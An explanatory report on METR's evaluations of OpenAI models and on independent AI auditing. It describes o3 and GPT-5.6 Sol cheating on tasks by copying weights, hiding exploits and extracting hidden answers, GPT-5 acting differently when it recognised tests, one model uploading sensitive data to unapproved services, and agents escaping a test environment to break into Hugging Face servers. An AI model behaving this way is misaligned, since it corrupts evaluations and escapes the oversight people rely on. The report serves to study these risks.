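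METR tested whether instructions would stop o3 from cheating on a task that involves speeding up a training script. It added one of four instructions to the prompt and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had almost no effect. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs, though METR acknowledged that the model could probably tell this scenario was contrived. METR knew of only one human expert who had cheated in a similar way on its tasks, even though the experts had a financial incentive to score well.

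A software engineer outside METR repeated the experiment as a one-week project for an AI safety course. The task was to make the training script faster while producing nearly the same model weights, and o3 could cheat by copying the reference weights instead of training. A language model judge found cheating in all ten of o3's runs. Forbidding o3 to copy the weights did not change the result, but when the engineer added a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in only three of ten runs.

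The engineer took this as a sign that o3 was treating the task as a competition. When the engineer then reworded the task as a casual request from a colleague, o3 went back to cheating. The drop from ten runs to three is too large to be luck alone, but ten runs with one warning can't establish why the warning worked. The replication makes it unlikely that the original result came from an oddity of METR's set-up, although the engineer used METR's published version of the task and only lightly checked the judge.

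METR's own counts of cheating are probably too low. On RE-Bench, its staff read the runs with suspiciously high scores. This doesn't work on HCAST, where many honest solutions get full marks, so METR had another model flag suspicious runs for people to check. When METR compared the two methods on runs by the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither found all five known cases, with four found through the model's flags and three through high scores.

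Deciding what counts as reward hacking can also be hard. On a programming-contest task, agents often tried to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR counted these attempts because the models might have learned the habit in training.

OpenAI helped METR look for cheating in o3's chain of thought without handing over all of it. METR wrote a classifier, and OpenAI ran it on a subset of 2,752 queries that METR had made to o3. OpenAI then gave METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 others chosen at random. In the flagged cases, o3 had reasoned about its exploits much as it described them in its visible output. METR saw no sign that o3 was sandbagging (deliberately holding back), but the model's outputs would not necessarily have revealed it.

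### How to score a run that cheats

METR has good reason to count a successful cheat as a failure. The model didn't do the task, and a trick that exploits a scoring program would usually be useless elsewhere. But the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, in which case the score is too low. Counting the cheat as a success can make the score too high, although breaking into a scoring program takes some of the skills an AI would need to replicate on its own. METR can also discard the run, but if models cheat more on hard tasks, the remaining runs are no longer a fair sample.

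Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a long task, solves it honestly twice, fails twice and cheats four times. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if it counts as success, and 50% if METR drops the cheating runs. The scoring rule alone can put this task on either side of the model's 50% horizon. This was a minor problem with o3, which cheated in about 1% of all its attempts.

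Cheating was a major problem by June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its enlarged task suite. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

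| Treatment of cheating runs | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. The highest is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure, and discarding the cheating runs left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the result to a scale that shows a person weighing 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots, which should make the person doubt the scale.

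METR had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol than to o3. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, although its communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. METR judged the model's capabilities from other benchmark scores provided by OpenAI and from the long-term trend, and relied little on its own measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research, which may well be right.

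The misbehaviour also occurred outside tests. According to Transformer, OpenAI replayed its employees' real coding tasks and found that in about one in 400, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service.

METR nevertheless found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It had explained in 2025 that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards it for cheating in ways the monitor misses. METR preferred that developers fix the flaw in the scoring program.

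In December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The rate of detected cheating would fall if models became more honest or if they hid their cheating better, so telling these explanations apart requires evidence from the models' training and internal use as well as from tests.

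## GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: from test scores to a judgement of risk

METR's report on GPT-5, published on 7 August 2025, went further than its earlier ones by judging whether the model could cause a catastrophe, either as it was or after modest further development. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, METR had three weeks for the evaluation, saw the model's chain of thought in some of the tests, and got answers to all its key background questions. These answers, called developer assurances, cover how OpenAI trained the model and uses it internally, and METR does not verify them.

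METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster. It also thought the model was unlikely to be capable of strategically misleading researchers about its abilities, sabotaging AI development, or rogue replication. METR tentatively judged that these conclusions held with some margin, so they would probably stay true after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

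The fourth conclusion partly answers METR's complaint that testing just before release comes too late for some dangers. With a margin, a test of one model also provides evidence about the next one before it exists. But METR later noticed that it had defined the margin by the result of further development, so nobody could tell whether a new model fell within it without measuring that model first. In its next report, METR used calendar time instead.

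GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for o3. The model was approaching the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. But METR found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed, and was confident that these failures reflected a real lack of ability.

A monitor based on o4-mini read 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. People who read some of the reasoning saw that GPT-5 sometimes recognised it was being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly named the task as a well-known METR challenge, but in others it guessed the wrong test or organisation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5 was less likely to mention being tested in the runs where it acted covertly. This is weak evidence that the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested.

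METR accepted that a sufficiently capable model could deliberately undermine such tests. It thought current models were far from able to do so convincingly and without detection, and that a sudden jump in that ability was unlikely given OpenAI's answers. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called the evaluation "a big step forward" and credited both the monitoring and the assurances.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: the score and its weak points

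METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, sets out the new method as an argument. METR measured the model, checked that the score wasn't far too low, projected the trend about six months ahead, and compared the result with what a catastrophe would require.

On 170 tasks, the model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 30 minutes. The 50% horizon had grown only about 18% in the three and a half months since GPT-5, but METR called the result on-trend because it fell between the predictions of two trend lines, one doubling every seven months and the other every four. METR also gave the model two software projects that it estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours each. The model and an earlier checkpoint failed all five attempts at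 each project, as GPT-5 had, though one attempt got notably further.

To see how far the score might be too low, METR recalculated the horizon under more generous assumptions:

| Treatment | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Main result, with cheating counted as failure | 2h 42m |
| Seven faulty tasks dropped | 3h 28m |
| Cheating counted as success | about 3h 50m |
| Both changes | about 5h 15m |

METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 runs for cheating. It flagged 27, and people confirmed 14 of them. The seven faulty tasks had ambiguous instructions or assumed tools that the agent lacked. METR looked for such faults only in failed runs, so dropping these tasks was bound to favour GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Dropping them also raised GPT-5's horizon by the same 28%, which suggests that the faults hadn't held the newer model back more than GPT-5.

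METR thought that even a time horizon of 5 hours 15 minutes was far from concerning. But the confidence interval for that figure runs from 2 hours to 17.4 hours, and its upper end exceeds the worst case METR later projected for the following April. The assumptions are deliberately generous, so this doesn't refute METR's judgement, but the safety margin is smaller than the central figure suggests.

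METR also tried Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and got a horizon of less than an hour, although it couldn't use exactly the same tasks. In a later comparison using GPT-5, METR (2026) found that Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5% of bootstrap samples (random resamplings of the data). METR therefore probably didn't miss much capability by using its own scaffold.

The check for sandbagging was weaker. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, about a tenth as many as for GPT-5, and only 31 of them came from its own research tasks. The monitor flagged seven runs, all of them false alarms. In an earlier test, a GPT-5 monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. Some of the reasoning contained odd phrases such as "code illusions", which made it harder to be sure what the model was considering. METR put more weight on its results agreeing with other benchmarks and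 with what OpenAI expected from the computing power used in training.

### The worst case for April 2026

METR then projected how far OpenAI's models could improve if the trend held. If *h*₀ is the current horizon, *T* the doubling time in days and *d* the number of days ahead, the projected horizon is

*h* = *h*₀ × 2^((*d* + 60)/*T*).

The extra 60 days start the trend early, in case OpenAI had equally capable models internally before the release. With the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and *d* counted to the end of April, a seven-month doubling time gives about 5.6 hours and a four-month doubling time about 9.7 hours. For its worst case, METR went beyond these central figures. It resampled its data many times to get a range of starting horizons and growth rates, and took the 97.5th percentile of the results, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Since other reasonable methods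 could give higher figures, METR used 20 hours as its final upper bound.

The calculation does not account for a break in the trend, for example from an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power. METR said it could not rule out such a break. It had also been making these forecasts for only about eight months.

One test of the forecast is METR's June 2026 measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the model's horizon at 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure. If OpenAI had the model 60 days before METR's report, as the forecast would assume, it had a model with an 11-hour horizon in late April. That is below the forecast's worst case but above what even the four-month trend would predict from the measured starting point.

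The scales differ, however. METR's enlarged task suite had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, so the worst case might correspond to between 15 and 21 hours on the new scale. The forecast held under METR's usual scoring rule, but discarding the cheating runs would put GPT-5.6 Sol well above METR's bound. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on this suite, so if OpenAI's models had passed the 20-hour bound, METR could not have measured by how much.

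Progress was also faster than forecasters close to METR had expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who had since joined METR, concluded that the January forecast was much too conservative. Opus 4.6 is an Anthropic model, so it doesn't contradict METR's forecast about OpenAI, but it brought the best public models near METR's worst case two months early.

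Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 METR had found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. One commentator's summary of the GPT-5 report put METR's level of concern at a time horizon of around 40 hours for 50% success, or 8 hours for 80%. Both accounts are second-hand and the task suites differ, but the margin below the level of concern that METR had in 2025 appears to be largely gone at 50% success. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

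### Why 20 hours counted as low risk

A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail at least half the time on tasks such as rebuilding a Flash video game after playing it, or setting up a language model service that keeps running when hardware fails. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, so the model would fail more than a fifth of the time on some day-long tasks.

METR then argued separately about each threat. For research to go ten times faster, people can spend at most a tenth of the original time on it. METR thought that reading, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail takes more than a tenth of the time a person would need to write it, at least in some areas. A tenfold speed-up would therefore need nearly full automation with very little oversight, which an unreliable model could not provide. The argument is sound as long as people check the code,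 but checking would not slow down a company willing to skip it.

METR expected rogue replication to require far more reliability than its tests do, because the police and fraud investigators would be looking for the AI. Earlier agents could solve hour-long coding problems but still make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

METR also drew on its randomised trial with experienced open-source developers in early 2025. The developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools made them faster. When METR ran an agent on a few of the same tasks, its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. These results are good evidence that test scores overstated usefulness at the time, but weaker evidence about models released a year later. METR never had a measured way to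 convert a time horizon into a risk of catastrophe, so that step rests on judgement.

The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report also covered less than the GPT-5 report. METR did not assess the model's alignment or misuse, and it dropped the general question of whether the model might sabotage work inside OpenAI. METR thought a convincing assessment of sabotage might need much deeper cooperation with the developer.

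### What METR took on trust

Several steps depend on statements that METR assumed were true:

| Step | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| The score reflects the model's real ability | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities. It had shared any tools or techniques known to improve performance drastically, and knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results. |
| The model was not hiding its ability | Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and METR's results fitted the increase in training compute. |
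| The model had no easy way to tamper with evidence | OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and kept some human oversight over its security-critical functions. |
| The 20-hour bound is high enough | OpenAI shared confidential information about METR's assumptions. |

The last row is the hardest for an outsider to assess, because readers can check the calculation but not why METR became more confident in the 20-hour bound. METR chose the 60-day shift before OpenAI told it anything, and the information it received later increased its confidence.

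The other answers are more specific, so a false one could at least embarrass OpenAI if it came out. But they cover only what OpenAI's staff knew, and a company can honestly report that it knows of no better technique and still overlook one. The assurances therefore protect more against OpenAI withholding information from METR than against both making the same mistake.

### Two weeks, three notices and a right of approval

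METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November. OpenAI supplied another on 7 November and told METR on 11 November to treat it as final. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected nearly all the published results after that warning, sent OpenAI a draft on 14 November and published on 19 November. The evaluation officially took two weeks, but METR had only two days between the warning and the draft, and a routine run normally takes at least a week.

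OpenAI provided versions with visible reasoning, but without a guarantee that it would not store what METR sent. When METR runs its private tasks on open models, it requires this guarantee from the companies that host them. The lack of a guarantee from OpenAI may help explain why METR read so few reasoning traces.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR could freely publish only the parts that relied on access the public now has.

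METR said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the report for confidential information but would not approve its conclusions about safety. The review led to no changes in METR's conclusions, takeaways or tone. METR thought it reasonable for developers to make sure that a report doesn't reveal their technical secrets, but warned that nobody should treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

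That warning is justified even if METR's account is accurate, because OpenAI might have treated an alarming conclusion differently from the favourable one it left alone. METR also restricts what the public hears, since its confidentiality policy is that staff should not comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) described the same weakness across the field. Evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and usually work under ad hoc confidential contracts. Developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. METR avoids depending on companies for money, but still depends on them for access. Three METR employees were among the paper's many authors, though authorship did not imply agreement with every claim. Brundage and colleagues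 wanted audits to cover whole companies and rely less on what companies say about themselves. They counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

### How readers took the reports

Forum readers were mostly interested in the growth curve. On LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers post, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, shared GPT-5's figures soon after the release, and one reader replied that the 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against the growth curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which that horizon reached about four hours by the end of the year. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought a 50% horizon of eight hours by August was a real possibility. After GPT-5, Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was somewhat faster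 than before, with horizons doubling about every 135 days, but without very large jumps.

Others questioned how much the reports could show. After GPT-5's release, one commentator pointed out that OpenAI's staff had spoken of more capable models inside the company, so the published results were not for OpenAI's best model. METR's 60-day shift in November addresses this only if the internal models were a short time ahead of the released ones. Another reviewer accepted the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max findings but noted that six months is not a long time to be confident about.

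Some readers were more worried by one of OpenAI's own tests, which uses 20 real research and engineering problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day. GPT-5 solved 2% of them and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 8%. That is a small number of problems, and OpenAI concluded that the newer model did not reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. But the problems are closer to AI research than most of METR's tasks, and the score rose proportionally much more than the time horizon, which increased by 18%.

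The press paid more attention to METR's other work. Most of the major coverage METR listed for the summer of 2025 was about its finding that AI tools had slowed developers down.

### From testing models to examining companies

In 2026 METR turned to how companies use their models internally, and in May it published a Frontier Risk Report on four companies' internal models. OpenAI updated its answers to the project's questionnaire when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, so the assurances had become a regular part of METR's evaluations. METR now proposes to examine developers' internal incidents, whether their agents could get away with causing serious harm, and how much automation is speeding up their research. By August it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to its funding update, so money was a smaller obstacle than access.

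In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

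In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to host independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to a continuing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control. Companies could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information. This written limit would replace the informal understanding METR had in 2025.

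The promises remain voluntary. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that independent evaluation still relied on the goodwill of a few companies, and that disputes over publishing findings had already begun. They also worried that evaluators working inside companies may come to see risk as the companies do. An Illinois law will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028.

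In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), covered both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

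The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that the handling of the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company.

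Neither side has made public exactly what Korbak told METR, so outsiders can't judge whether he broke a reasonable rule. The dispute still matters for METR's method, because an evaluator that relies on a company's answers needs employees to feel free to answer fully.
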